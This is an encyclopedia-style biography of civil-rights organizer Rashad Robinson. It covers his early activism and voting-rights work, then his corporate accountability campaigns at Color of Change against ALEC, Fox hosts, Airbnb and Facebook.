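# Rashad Robinson: Civil-Rights Organizer and Former President of Color of Change

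## Early organizing and arrival at Color of Change, 1997 to 2011

Rashad Robinson (born 1979) is an American civil-rights organizer. From May 2011 to December 2024 he led Color of Change, a racial-justice group that began online in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina. He is best known for corporate accountability campaigns, which pressure a company through its customers, staff, advertisers or the press to change what it does or funds. Under him, the group extended these campaigns from cable television to conservative lobbying, payment processing and eventually the algorithms of Facebook and other technology firms. He left after layoffs and a labor dispute, and in July 2026 he published a strategy handbook, *From Presence to Power*.

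The book's title is a fair guide to why his career is of interest. At a Long Island NAACP luncheon in February 2018, Robinson warned against mistaking presence for power. Presence means being visible or represented, while he defined power as "the ability to change the rules," written or unwritten (RiverheadLOCAL, 2018). Many movements have had presence without power, and Robinson uses his campaigns to try to turn one into the other. Outsiders can partly check the results, since they can see whether a company drops a sponsorship. His early years are harder to check because the record consists largely of his own recollections and his employers' biographies, and in a couple of places the biographies give him a bigger role than the dated documents do.

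### Riverhead and Marymount

Robinson grew up in Riverhead, a town on the largely white eastern end of Long Island, New York. In some years of elementary school, he was the only Black child in his class or one of two. His book opens with an incident from the early 1990s, which RiverheadLOCAL (2026) retold. A white assistant principal at the high school picked seven Black students for a police lineup in a robbery case and promised them $15 each, without asking their parents. Robinson, then in middle school, was not among them. He concluded that an institution could treat Black children as available for use and answer to nobody for it.

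Robinson's first campaign came in his senior year of high school. A drugstore had stopped serving students during school hours on the assumption that they were truants, although students were allowed to leave campus during breaks. Robinson told The Root in late 2011 that dozens of students at a time marched on the sidewalk outside, that television crews and the newspaper *Newsday* came, and that the store quickly gave in. RiverheadLOCAL (2013) identified the store as the Rite Aid pharmacy. The Riverhead News-Review's *Q&A with Riverhead-grown political activist Rashad Robinson* describes a wider boycott of Rite Aid and two other stores on the same road, Waldbaum's and The Wall. The versions are compatible if Rite Aid was the main target. The victory was small and Robinson is the main source for it, but the campaign resembled his later work in that customers objected to a business's rule and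 drew publicity that its managers would rather have avoided.

Robinson's parents were both active in the NAACP and in local politics, and he became involved in the local chapter himself, according to Native Son's *Rashad Robinson*. At 14 he knocked on doors for a candidate, and at about the same age he began hosting a monthly public-access television show on teenagers' concerns. A Main Street shoe-store owner helped sponsor the show. In the 2018 speech, Robinson thanked Lucius Ware, president of the NAACP's Eastern Long Island branch, for support and advice, and said he "literally would not be here today" without the organization.

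Robinson left high school in 1997 and went to Marymount University in Arlington, Virginia. According to FairVote's *Rashad Robinson*, a biography posted by his first employer, he majored in politics and was student body president two years in a row. The education entry in an online résumé, DoYouBuzz's *Rashad Robinson*, reads "Marymount College," but this is almost certainly a slip, since the résumé's own summary and the FairVote biography both name the university. Neither source gives a graduation year. 2001 is a reasonable guess, because it is four years after he left high school and he had a senior job in election reform by November 2002.

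### Voting rights and the Nebraska repeal

Robinson was national field director at the Center for Voting and Democracy, now called FairVote, which campaigns to change how votes turn into seats. He testified before commissions that were reviewing city charters, ran regional training workshops and wrote for the press. On Election Day 2002, the *Los Angeles Times* printed *Demography vs. Democracy*, an opinion piece he wrote with Steven Hill, the center's senior analyst. Only 12 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 had voted in the 1998 midterms. Hill and Robinson (2002) blamed winner-take-all elections rather than apathy, since young people were volunteering more than ever. They argued that a close race in this system depends on a few undecided voters, so campaigns use polls to find those voters and ignore the rest. Young people then stay home, which gives campaigns more reason to ignore them.

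Hill and Robinson's remedies included proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote, and instant runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, the last-placed candidate drops out and those ballots pass to their next choice, and this repeats until someone has a majority. The essay cites higher turnout in countries with proportional representation, but this evidence is weak because those countries differ from the United States in many other ways. Still, the essay looks for the cause of a bad outcome in the incentives of the people making decisions, and Robinson continued to take that approach.

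In November 2003 the center brought more than 500 people to Washington for a conference called Claim Democracy. Color of Change (2011), in *ColorOfChange.org announces Rashad Robinson as new Executive Director*, described Robinson as the conference's lead organizer. Hill and the center's director, Rob Richie, wrote in The Progressive Populist that Robinson was among the speakers who urged people to start small, for instance by adopting a fairer voting system in a local school. By September 2004 Robinson had left the field job. That month's newsletter, Richie (2004), in *Fair Elections Update*, lists him as campaign manager to Malia Lazu, a contestant on the Showtime reality series *American Candidate*. FairVote's later biography says he was a contestant himself, for ten weeks. The newsletter is the better source for his role at that stage because it went out while the show was on the air.

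He then became communications director of the Right to Vote Campaign, a post his résumé dates to 2004 and 2005. Eight national organizations, including the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union, ran the campaign jointly to end felony disenfranchisement, the practice of taking the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes. The rules vary by state. Some states restore the vote on release from prison, some after parole or probation, and some have withheld it for life. The Supreme Court allowed the practice in 1974 and, as the election-law blog State of Elections (2016) explains, later held such a law unconstitutional only on evidence of purposeful racial discrimination, so reformers had to work mostly through legislatures. The campaign's director, Robin Templeton, put the number of disenfranchised people at nearly 5 million, or 1 in 43 Americans, in the Institute for Public Accuracy's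 *Millions of Americans Not Allowed to Vote*. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Free the Vote* puts the total at 5.3 million, of whom 38 percent were Black.

Nebraska had one of the harshest felon voting laws. People convicted of a felony lost the vote for life unless the state's Board of Pardons restored it, and they could not petition the board until ten years had passed. About 1,000 people a year finished their sentences, but the board received only 145 petitions in fiscal year 2003–2004, according to Prison Legal News' *Nebraska Law Automatically Restores Felon Voting Rights*. In late 2004 a legislative commission recommended restoring the vote automatically at the end of a sentence, and state senator DiAnna Schimek introduced LB 53 to do so. Schimek (2017) recalled in *Restoring felon voting rights is constitutional, overdue* that she accepted a two-year wait to get the bill out of committee.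 The legislature passed it and, on March 10, 2005, overrode Governor Dave Heineman's veto.

Opponents objected on moral and legal grounds. *Restored voting rights are insult to families, victims* (2005), an editorial in Nebraska's McCook Gazette, called the override a slap in the face to victims of violent crime and argued that the law should at least have excluded violent offenders. Two former attorneys general had advised that only the pardons board, not the legislature, could restore the right. The sponsor countered with a constitutional analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The legal dispute continued into 2024, when Nebraska abolished the two-year wait. The attorney general declared both laws unconstitutional, and the state's top election official told local offices to stop registering people. The Brennan Center's *Disenfranchisement in Nebraska* reports that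 the Nebraska Supreme Court ordered officials that October to apply both laws. More than 12,000 Nebraskans still cannot vote because they are in prison, on probation or on parole, according to The Sentencing Project's *Nebraska Should Restore Voting Rights to Over 12000 Citizens* (2025).

Robinson wrote about the override for the campaign. His job was also to deal with reporters, train spokespeople and find language that made a little-known penalty sound like a denial of democracy, while Schimek and her colleagues secured the votes for the override.

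### GLAAD

Robinson next worked at GLAAD, then short for the Gay & Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation, which tries to change how news and entertainment portray lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. He started as director of regional media and rose to senior director of media programs. In the senior role, he oversaw the staff who dealt with national news, entertainment, local media, young adults, people of color and religious audiences.

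A media-advocacy group monitors what networks air and publishes the results in a form reporters can use. It offers journalists people to interview and words to use or avoid. It also asks producers for specific changes and complains to regulators if that fails. Because the group cannot order a network to do anything, these methods depend on executives caring what the public, their staff or their advertisers will think of them.

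According to his résumé, Robinson initiated the Network Responsibility Index, a GLAAD report card that graded television networks on their portrayal of gay people. He called it one of his signature projects in an interview with the Riverhead News-Review. He recalled that GLAAD gave Fox a failing grade and that the network then introduced several new programs, including *Glee*, a high-school musical series that began in 2009. The timing suggests that the grade may have influenced Fox but doesn't establish it, since networks also have many commercial reasons to order a show.

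When GLAAD (2011) announced Herndon Graddick as the new senior director that April, it credited Graddick, until then the department's deputy director, with leading a complaint to the Federal Communications Commission about the Spanish-language talk show *José Luis Sin Censura* and with getting anti-gay language out of Universal Pictures' trailer for the 2011 film *The Dilemma*. Robinson led GLAAD's move into digital media from 2008, and his work in these years also included social-media training for advocates.

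Robinson's documented work at GLAAD supports crediting him with at most a share in the general shift in public opinion on same-sex marriage, but some biographies go much further. *Rashad Robinson*, a profile on the website of the organization Sankofa, credits his strategies and leadership with "a critical role" in securing the right to marry. He ran programs at GLAAD, a prominent gay-rights group, while opinion was shifting, but he left in the spring of 2011, four years before the Supreme Court established the right nationwide. Couples, lawyers and state campaigns had also been fighting for it since long before he arrived.

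### Color of Change before Robinson

Color of Change came out of anger at the response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005 and stranded many of its Black residents. Van Jones, a civil-rights advocate, was frustrated with the government and with progressive groups such as MoveOn, which were raising money for victims when he wanted them to demand action from President George W. Bush. James Rucker, an online campaign organizer at MoveOn, felt much the same. The two told Stanford Social Innovation Review that they launched the new group with a mass email asking people to sign a petition. Rucker became its first executive director and did most of the work to build it.

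Color of Change took its method from MoveOn. An organizer emails a list about something in the news and asks for one quick act, usually a signature. Everyone who signs gives an email address and receives the next request, so each controversy enlarges the list. A "member" is anyone on the list who has taken such an action, and members pay no dues. The model is cheap to run and very fast. Its weakness is that signing takes almost no effort, and the person who receives the petition knows it. The lawyer and writer Michelle Alexander, who admired the group, told the same magazine that online advocacy alone could not build the human connection a movement needs.

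Color of Change had its first national success in 2007, when it took up the cause of the Jena Six, six Black teenagers in Jena, Louisiana, charged over the beating of a white schoolmate. It raised $212,000 for their legal defense, mostly through online donations, and its membership tripled. Howard Witt of the *Chicago Tribune* singled it out as the only national civil-rights group to account fully for how it used the money. A petition drive for Troy Davis, a prisoner on Georgia's death row, began in 2008. Supporters eventually delivered more than 666,000 petitions, but the state's pardons board refused clemency, and Georgia executed him in September 2011.

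In the summer of 2009, the Fox News host Glenn Beck said that President Barack Obama was a racist with a "deep-seated hatred for white people." Color of Change started a petition, gathered 285,000 signatures, and took it to the companies that advertised on Beck's program. Nearly 300 of them withdrew, but they moved their commercials to other Fox shows, so the network kept their business. The campaign's role in Beck's departure from Fox in 2011 is less certain than most accounts suggest, because he stayed on the air for almost two more years, long enough for other reasons to come into play. The campaign clearly did make the program unattractive to respectable advertisers. Robinson joked to The Root that by the end its sponsors were mail-in gold buyers and makers of home face-lifts, "Not McDonald's or Johnson & Johnson."

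### The 2011 appointment

Robinson inherited that victory, though profiles of him often mention it. He took over on May 2, 2011, shortly before Beck left, and Rucker stayed on as chairman of the board. Color of Change said it had more than 750,000 members when it announced his appointment, and already called itself the largest African-American online political organization in the country. The Riverhead News-Review gave the membership as 65,000 some months later, which must be a mistake. Robinson had worked on election law and on television, and called himself a long-time member of the group.

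Color of Change hired Robinson as executive director. His résumé lists him as "President" for all of 2011 to 2024, and many later biographies also use that title, but documents from the time do not support this. RiverheadLOCAL's June 2013 profile called him executive director, as did both local news outlets when they covered his NAACP speech in February 2018. The Atlantic Fellows for Racial Equity's *Rashad Robinson*, a page for a fellowship he joined in 2017, has "President" in the heading and "Executive Director" in the first sentence. His title probably changed around 2017 or 2018, and executive director is the correct title for the campaigns of his first years.

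## Growth and corporate campaigns, 2011 to 2022

Color of Change had five full-time employees when Robinson took over, and he accepted a pay cut to join. In a 2020 *Fast Company* interview, available as Color of Change's *The Loudest Voice*, he recalled wondering whether he would have money to pay the staff three months later. His first campaign asked NBC to end *Celebrity Apprentice* while its host, Donald Trump, was promoting a conspiracy theory about President Obama's birth, but NBC kept the show.

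In late 2011, Robinson began the campaign that established the group's reputation under his leadership, targeting the companies behind ALEC rather than ALEC itself. Organizers call an opponent's supporters secondary targets. A company that funds a political group is easier to sway than the group because it has its own reputation to protect and often has little stake in the group's most disputed positions. Unions used the tactic so effectively that Congress restricted their use of it in 1947, as a commentary in Capitol Fax's *Google severs ties with ALEC* (2014) points out. The earlier campaign against Glenn Beck had used it on advertisers.

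### The campaign against ALEC

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) holds closed meetings where companies and mostly Republican state legislators agree on model bills, which the legislators then introduce in their states. Legislators paid $50 each to belong. In 2010 their dues made up about $85,000 of ALEC's $7.2 million income, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pressured Companies Leave ALEC* (2012), so the organization depended on corporate money. Few voters had heard of it. Robinson later used ALEC to explain his distinction between presence and power, telling Windy City Times (2017) that its bills passed even though nobody from the organization appeared on television.

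Color of Change turned its attention to ALEC because of voter-ID laws, which several states adopted after Republican gains in the 2010 elections. The group's members believed the laws were aimed at Black voters, and Robinson's staff noticed that the bills were nearly identical from state to state. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, and Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, had already been investigating ALEC and publicizing its model bills and the names of its corporate members, so anyone could connect a household brand to a particular bill.

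On December 8, 2011, the group emailed its more than 800,000 members and asked them to sign a petition telling companies to stop funding ALEC. Color of Change (2011) claimed that voter-ID bills linked to ALEC had passed in seven states and that such laws could disenfranchise up to 5 million people. It cited a *Mother Jones* article for that number, but the article's headline was more cautious, referring to making it harder for 5 million people to vote.

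The email named no companies. Gabriel Rey-Goodlatte, the group's director of strategy, told Nonprofit Quarterly that this gave executives a fair chance to reconsider and leave quietly. The staff had chosen large, well-known companies with many Black customers and employees, and meanwhile wrote to and called their executives. Executives tended to answer that they gave money to both political sides, and Robinson replied that there were not two sides to Black people voting. Few companies wanted to have that argument in public. If a company still refused, the organizers showed it the website they were about to launch and their plans for the rest of the campaign. PepsiCo told them before the end of the year that it would not renew its membership.

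Most of the other companies did not leave until after George Zimmerman shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, in Sanford, Florida, in February 2012. Florida had a "stand your ground" law, which allows people who feel threatened to use deadly force. That March, the Center for Public Integrity reported that ALEC had helped the National Rifle Association (NRA) promote similar laws nationwide. (Robinson told Windy City Times that Walmart, an ALEC member that sold guns, wrote the law, but the Center's reporting gives the leading role to the NRA.) Color of Change added the gun laws to its complaint, stopped the private talks and gave some companies 48 hours to leave.

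The organizers targeted Coca-Cola first because its biggest competitor had already left ALEC. The Root's *Coca-Cola, Kraft Pull Support From ALEC* (2012) reports that on the morning of April 4, they asked small groups of members to call the company. They then posted a tweet accusing it of undermining voting rights and linked to a page that explained ALEC's role and asked readers to call. Coca-Cola had quit ALEC by that night. A senior vice president phoned Robinson with the news, and Robinson promised to stop the calls.

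Robinson estimated for the Associated Press (2012) that Coca-Cola had received 300 to 400 calls and emails. That is very few for a company of its size, so its executives were probably reacting to what they expected to come next. The company may also have already been leaving ALEC. The Center for Media and Democracy was running its own campaign against Coca-Cola. According to PRWatch's *Breaking News*, the center's news site, ALEC had removed the company from its online list of corporate board members by the week before.

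Kraft left the next day. McDonald's, which had at first defended its membership, announced its departure on April 10. The companies said little about the laws. Coca-Cola said it had joined to oppose taxes on food and drink, and Kraft mentioned limited resources. On April 17 ALEC closed its Public Safety and Elections task force, which was responsible for its model voter-ID and stand-your-ground laws. Lichtblau (2012) reported in the *New York Times* article *Martin Death Spurs Group to Readjust Policy Focus* that Chip Rogers, a Georgia state senator who spoke for ALEC, said ALEC had already been discussing a narrower agenda and that the controversy "may have sped up the process."

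Amazon followed on May 24, during its annual shareholders' meeting in Seattle, while several hundred people stood outside with 511,160 petition signatures that the company refused to accept. By Color of Change's account, nearly 100,000 of its members had signed. The rest came through partners such as CREDO Action and People for the American Way. Working Washington, a local labor coalition, helped organize the rally. Amazon's spokeswoman was slightly franker than Coca-Cola had been about the reason, telling the Associated Press that the company was leaving partly because of ALEC's positions "on issues unrelated to our business" (*Amazon.com drops affiliation with political group*, 2012). Color of Change counted Amazon as the 16th company to leave.

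### What ALEC lost and what it kept

The group's best-known claim is that it forced more than 100 corporations out of ALEC. The number is believable, since Brendan Fischer of the Center for Media and Democracy separately counted over 90 departures, but "forced" is too strong for some of them. SourceWatch's *Corporations that Have Cut Ties to ALEC* records that Intuit, the software company, told the center it had let its membership lapse in 2011. Google and Facebook left in September 2014, when the main complaint was ALEC's work against climate legislation. Color of Change shared credit for the first 50 exits at the time, naming the center, Common Cause, ProgressNow and CREDO as partners in its statement *ColorOfChange Applauds Blue Cross Blue Shield Association’s Decision to End its Membership*.

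The departures hurt ALEC financially. ThinkProgress' *Three Signs That The Power Of Secret Lobbying Group ALEC Is Fading* cites internal papers that *The Guardian* obtained in 2013, which showed that ALEC's corporate members fell from 280 in 2011 to 214 two years later, and its legislators from 2,200 to 1,810. In the first half of 2013, ALEC's income was more than a third below projections. Fischer reported that it ended the year with a deficit of $1,188,421 because it had barely reduced its spending. ALEC also gave up its Washington office and moved to Virginia. It drew up a "Prodigal Son Project" to win back the companies it had lost and listed new prospects, including Boeing and Microsoft, which led Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) to warn that an obituary would be premature.

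The warning was right. Closing the task force did not undo laws that states had already passed, and within days the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, told Salon that it would take over ALEC's election work. ALEC continued to shape state law on other subjects. Legislators introduced nearly 2,900 bills based on its models from 2010 through 2018 and enacted more than 600, according to an analysis by *USA Today* and the *Arizona Republic*, published with the Center for Public Integrity.

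ALEC eventually returned to election policy. In 2019 it set up a private working group on redistricting, ballot measures and election law, according to a letter that the League of Women Voters (2021) and allied groups sent to ALEC's corporate members. In May 2025 it announced a Process and Procedures Task Force, whose first meeting agenda included stronger voter-ID requirements. ALEC has since cited, in a Supreme Court brief, an August 2026 model policy on documentary proof of citizenship for voter registration.

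Robinson defined power as the ability to change the rules, and by that measure the campaign achieved less than its reputation suggests. It made ALEC, a hidden organization, visible and riskier to support, and it kept ALEC out of election law for about seven years, but voter-ID and stand-your-ground laws remained. Robinson acknowledged the general problem, telling Windy City Times that forcing a decision on social media without changing the rules was like playing whack-a-mole.

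### From O'Reilly to *Cops*

In several later campaigns, as with ALEC, the group pressed a target for months or years with modest results, and then a scandal or a killing led the target to reconsider within days. This makes it hard to tell how much credit Robinson deserves. The crisis might have been enough without him, but when companies came under sudden pressure, the group already had an organized campaign with a specific demand.

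In 2015, Color of Change asked advertisers to leave the program of Bill O'Reilly, the most popular host on Fox News, after reports that he had invented a story about protesters attacking him during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. (*Fast Company* dates the start of the campaign to 2014.) He stayed on the air. In early April 2017, the *New York Times* reported that O'Reilly and Fox had paid about $13 million to settle complaints from five women, most of them over sexual harassment. Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai pulled their commercials two days later. Color of Change launched a new petition to advertisers with the women's group UltraViolet, the National Organization for Women, the watchdog Media Matters and Sleeping Giants, an anonymous network of people in advertising. The groups also protested outside Fox's headquarters, and UltraViolet hired a plane to tow a banner around Manhattan.

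By April 6, O'Reilly's program was down to seven commercials, according to a CNN report quoted by WBUR (2017). Fox dismissed him on April 19. In Common Dreams' *Activist-Driven Advertiser Boycott a Key Factor in O'Reilly's Demise* (2017), Color of Change counted 77 lost advertisers and called its own role critical. The network had other reasons to act. Women inside the company were angry, and Fox had removed its chairman, Roger Ailes, over harassment the summer before. Fox also limited its financial losses by moving the advertisers to other shows, Fortune (2017) reported, as it had done with Beck. A Sleeping Giants organizer gave a fair assessment in the Los Angeles Times' *How a social media campaign helped drive Bill O’Reilly out of Fox* (2017): "We can take some of the credit, but not all of it."

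In August 2017, white supremacists held the deadly Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. *Trump Council CEOs Had Been Pressured to Step Down For Months* (Zarya, 2017) reports that Color of Change had been asking executives since January to resign from President Trump's business advisory councils. In the two days after the rally, the group's supporters sent more than 225,000 messages, and two councils disbanded. The executives said they had acted on conscience. Bloomberg's *Color of Change's Hashtag Activism Brings Trump Allies to Heel* (2017) called the outcome the group's biggest victory so far.

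The group also demanded that card companies and payment start-ups stop processing money for white nationalists. It again approached companies privately first, then used the hashtag #NoBloodMoney against those that would not cooperate. By April 2018, three fundraising sites popular with the far right, Wesearchr, Hatreon and GoyFundMe, were offline. The white nationalist Richard Spencer had to raise legal fees through newer, less tested services, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Richard Spencer would like a donation, please* (2018). This suggests that the closures made fundraising harder but did not stop it. How much Color of Change contributed is uncertain, because payment companies had their own reasons to drop such customers after Charlottesville.

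Local prosecutors answer to voters, so Color of Change pressured them through elections. It wanted them to send fewer people to prison, hold police officers accountable for killings, and stop seeking money bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail before trial. In 2018 Arisha Hatch, who ran the group's campaigns, launched a political action committee to support candidates who agreed. *Fast Company* credited the group with helping to elect more than a dozen prosecutors in that year's midterms. Those wins are weak evidence of its influence, because a committee that backs strong candidates will have many winners whether or not its support made the difference, and these candidates also had local organizers behind them. In 2019 the group used *When They See Us*, Ava DuVernay's television series about five teenagers wrongly convicted in New York, to interest Black voters in elections they often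 ignored.

The campaign against *Cops* took longest. The program had followed police officers on patrol since 1989, and Color of Change regarded it as publicity for the police that taught viewers to see Black people as criminals. In early 2013 the group asked Fox not to renew the show, petitioned its executives and advertisers, and met with the network. Fox dropped it that May, while the organizers were still planning a protest. Spike TV, later the Paramount Network, soon picked it up and kept it for seven years. Paramount canceled it in June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. Robinson heard the news on a video call with his staff and asked whether the show was "canceled canceled." The producers kept making episodes for foreign markets, however, and Fox's streaming service revived the show for American viewers in 2021. The campaign had already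 given Paramount reasons to drop *Cops*, but the protests were probably the immediate cause, given the timing.

### The objection about speech

Conservatives have objected from the start that these campaigns punish people for lawful opinions by threatening whoever does business with them. ALEC's executive director, Ron Scheberle, called the 2012 effort "a well-funded, expertly coordinated intimidation campaign," although Color of Change had a budget of only half a million dollars in 2010. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Color of Change* (2012) listed the group's attempts to remove conservative commentators from television under the heading "Silencing Dissenting Opinion." The National Center was itself involved, since it was offering that same month to take over ALEC's election work.

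Robinson answered this criticism during the O'Reilly campaign, telling WBUR that companies had every right to sponsor such shows and the public had a right to respond. A customer who complains to Coca-Cola is also speaking, and nobody has a right to Coca-Cola's money. Some of his critics accepted this in practice. When Amazon left ALEC, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2012) urged readers to use their "customer clout" to make the company reverse its decision.

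The reply is weaker for payment services. A host who loses Mercedes-Benz can look for another sponsor, but an organization that loses Mastercard has few alternatives, and without card payments it may struggle to take donations online at all. Mistakes therefore matter more, and critics say the group made some. InfluenceWatch's *Color of Change*, a profile from a conservative research project, says the list of supposed white supremacist groups included a Black church, organizations run by Jews, Arabs and former Muslims, and the American College of Pediatricians. In 2018 Mastercard stopped processing donations to the David Horowitz Freedom Center, a conservative group, but reversed the decision after a public outcry. InfluenceWatch is hostile to Color of Change, and so is the account it relies on for the list. Still, a group can promote prejudice without being white supremacist, and a campaign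 asking companies to cut off white supremacists needs to distinguish the two.

### Members, money and honors

Winning campaigns brought in more members, which made the next threat more credible. But a single signature made someone a member, so the total is a poor measure of how many people would act again. Nearly 100,000 people signed the ALEC petition, at most about one in eight of the members at the time, and Coca-Cola gave in after a few hundred calls.

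Stanford Social Innovation Review's profile put the membership at 1.3 million in about 2016. By the spring of 2020 the email list had grown only to 1.7 million. By October it had passed 7 million, and the text-message list had grown from around 100,000 people to nearly 6 million. More than nine-tenths of the growth since 2016 came in roughly six months, as Floyd's murder set off an enormous wave of online petitions. Most of the new members had presumably signed one of these in a moment of grief or anger, and many may have had no other connection to the group. Even so, companies had to take a list of that size seriously, as Facebook found when Color of Change helped organize an advertising boycott that summer.

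The staff grew more steadily, from five in 2011 to about 30 by the time of the Stanford profile and 153 in late 2020. Robinson opened offices in New York, Washington and Hollywood. The group refused corporate donations, so it was free to attack any company but depended on foundations and individuals for money. The Ford Foundation gave about $4 million between 2010 and the middle of the decade, and the actors Jennifer Aniston and Brad Pitt gave $1 million each in June 2020.

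The group has two main legal parts, a lobbying arm and a charitable Education Fund. The lobbying arm, which ran many of the campaigns, took in $19.1 million in 2021 and spent $11.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch. That spending was more than twenty times the 2010 budget of half a million dollars. Because the Education Fund keeps separate accounts, the lobbying arm's figures understate the size of the whole operation. The 2021 figures also come from an exceptional period. In 2023, the year of the layoffs, the arm reported $4.0 million in revenue and $11.6 million in expenses on its tax return.

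Color of Change and Robinson received most of their honors during these years of growth. *Fast Company* ranked the organization the sixth most innovative company in the world in 2015 and second among nonprofits in 2018, according to Color of Change's *Meet our team*. Robinson appeared on The Root 100, an annual list of influential African Americans, four years in a row, according to a biography on SourceWatch. The same biography lists awards from the think tank Demos and from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. He received honorary degrees from St. Mary's College of Maryland in 2015 and Georgetown University in 2022.

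## Campaigns on technology companies and algorithms, 2014 to 2024

Color of Change reached nearly all its members online, so it had its own stake in the rules for internet providers. Net neutrality requires companies such as Comcast and Verizon to treat all traffic equally, without blocking a site, slowing it down or charging it for better delivery. Robinson's biography at the Council on Foundations credits him with "framing net neutrality as a civil rights issue." *The Black Tech Agenda*, a 2022 policy platform from Color of Change, argues that it is one because Black communities organize online, and a provider that can favor some traffic can make their political voices harder to hear or charge them more to connect. Federal regulators adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

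In 2014 the group turned to technology companies. It helped lead the campaign that got Twitter to publish figures on the makeup of its workforce for the first time, according to *Seven years of toil*, Protocol's 2020 account of the group's work on the industry. Such figures measure what Robinson calls presence, and he treated them mainly as a symptom, reasoning that a company with a diversity problem has other problems too. Arisha Hatch and a consultant interviewed employees at Facebook, Google, Apple, Twitter and several other firms, and Hatch concluded that well-meaning companies were undoing decades of Black activism on voting rights, housing discrimination and surveillance. The group raised money for a technology program and hired Brandi Collins-Dexter to run it.

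### Airbnb

Airbnb was an early target. Black travelers were using the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts who turned them away. The company had hesitated to meet Color of Change but agreed once the hashtag spread, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, attended the 2016 meeting. Robinson told him about his own grandfather, who grew up in the segregated South and decades later still hesitated to stop on long drives. Robinson told Protocol that he also meant the story as a warning of how he would talk about Airbnb in public if it did nothing.

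Chesky asked for two weeks before the group started a campaign, and a few weeks later he announced a civil rights audit, a review of how a company's policies and products affect groups that anti-discrimination law protects. Airbnb said it had already been considering one. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, conducted the audit and reported that September. Airbnb then set up a team of engineers and data scientists to look for bias and required all users to accept a nondiscrimination policy. It also stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph before booking, though a name can also suggest a guest's race. By 2020 it had removed 1.3 million people for refusing to accept the policy. The removals show that the company was willing to lose customers, but not how many of those people would have discriminated or whether Black guests found it easier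 to book.

Airbnb later started Project Lighthouse with Color of Change and the research group Upturn to measure how a person's perceived race affects their experience on the site. Robinson continued to criticize Airbnb's risk-assessment tools, which he said still shut people out, but Collins-Dexter called the company's plan the most robust she had seen from a corporation. Airbnb was a relatively easy case because it loses money when hosts reject paying guests. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, and Color of Change eventually objected to the system that determined who saw the ads.

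### The Facebook audit

Color of Change began asking Facebook for an audit in 2016, after police in Baltimore County, Maryland, killed Korryn Gaines, a 23-year-old Black woman, in a standoff. Facebook had deactivated her account during the standoff at the police's request, and Out (2018) traced the group's demand to that cooperation. The group also complained that Facebook let people publish Black activists' private details and enforced its rules on threats unevenly. Other organizations joined the call after reports that Russian accounts had targeted Black voters before the 2016 election. In 2018 Murphy began an audit for Facebook with the law firm Relman Colfax.

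That November, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had hired Definers Public Affairs, a Republican opposition-research firm, to look into its critics and their financial ties to the billionaire donor George Soros. The newspaper named Color of Change as one of those critics. Within a week, Facebook's departing communications chief, Elliot Schrage, confirmed that Definers had researched Soros and the groups behind an anti-Facebook coalition, and had passed documents to the press.

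Robinson demanded a meeting and soon got one with Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second-in-command, who apologized. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, came in, exchanged a few platitudes with Robinson and left without sitting down. Robinson asked Sandberg to publish the audit's first results before the end of the year, and she agreed. Color of Change announced that it had secured "key concessions," although Facebook said it had already settled on that date.

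The relationship did not improve much. In 2019 the two organizations planned a day-long event in Atlanta for more than 100 civil-rights groups, and the same week Facebook publicly confirmed that it would not fact-check politicians. Later, at a dinner at Zuckerberg's house, Robinson argued with him about why Facebook treated the far-right outlet Breitbart as a trusted news source.

Murphy's third and final report, an 89-page document, came out on July 8, 2020. In it, she called Facebook's approach to civil rights "reactive and piecemeal." She also listed changes the company had made during the audit. It had banned praise of white nationalism, written a policy against interference with the census, widened its rules on voter suppression and promised to hire a vice president for civil rights. Facebook still exempted politicians from fact-checking.

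### Stop Hate for Profit

When that report appeared, Robinson and his allies were a week into an advertising boycott. In late May, Facebook had left up posts in which President Trump cast doubt on voting by mail and, after George Floyd's murder, threatened that looters would be shot. Zuckerberg defended the decisions on a video call with Robinson and two civil-rights lawyers, Vanita Gupta and Sherrilyn Ifill. Robinson said he left the call thinking, "We need to do the boycott."

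Sleeping Giants, the network that had pressed Bill O'Reilly's advertisers, proposed an advertising boycott of Facebook. Color of Change had avoided the tactic before because Facebook was so large, but it was now compiling a list of companies that had publicly endorsed racial justice after George Floyd's death, and it could ask them to act on their statements. On June 17, 2020, the two groups joined the NAACP, the Anti-Defamation League, Free Press and Common Sense Media in asking large advertisers to stop buying Facebook ads for July (Common Sense Media, 2020). Mozilla and two Latino organizations, LULAC and the National Hispanic Media Coalition, also took part.

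The coalition's ten demands included a top executive with civil-rights expertise, regular independent audits, the removal of white-supremacist groups and an end to the exemption for politicians. No company had signed up at the launch, but more than 400 had done so two weeks later, according to WHYY's *Over 400 advertisers hit pause on Facebook, threatening $70 billion juggernaut*. The NAACP (2020) put the final count at more than 1,100.

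Zuckerberg and Sandberg met four of the organizers by video on July 7. Robinson told Fortune (2020) that the executives had come "expecting an A for attendance" and had not answered the coalition's questions. By the organizers' account, the company replied that it was removing 89 percent of hateful content. Facebook had published a similar figure in May, but it was the share of removed hate speech that the company's software had found before any user complained. A company can score well on that measure while leaving most hate speech up. Facebook promised to have an outside auditor examine whether it was using the right metrics.

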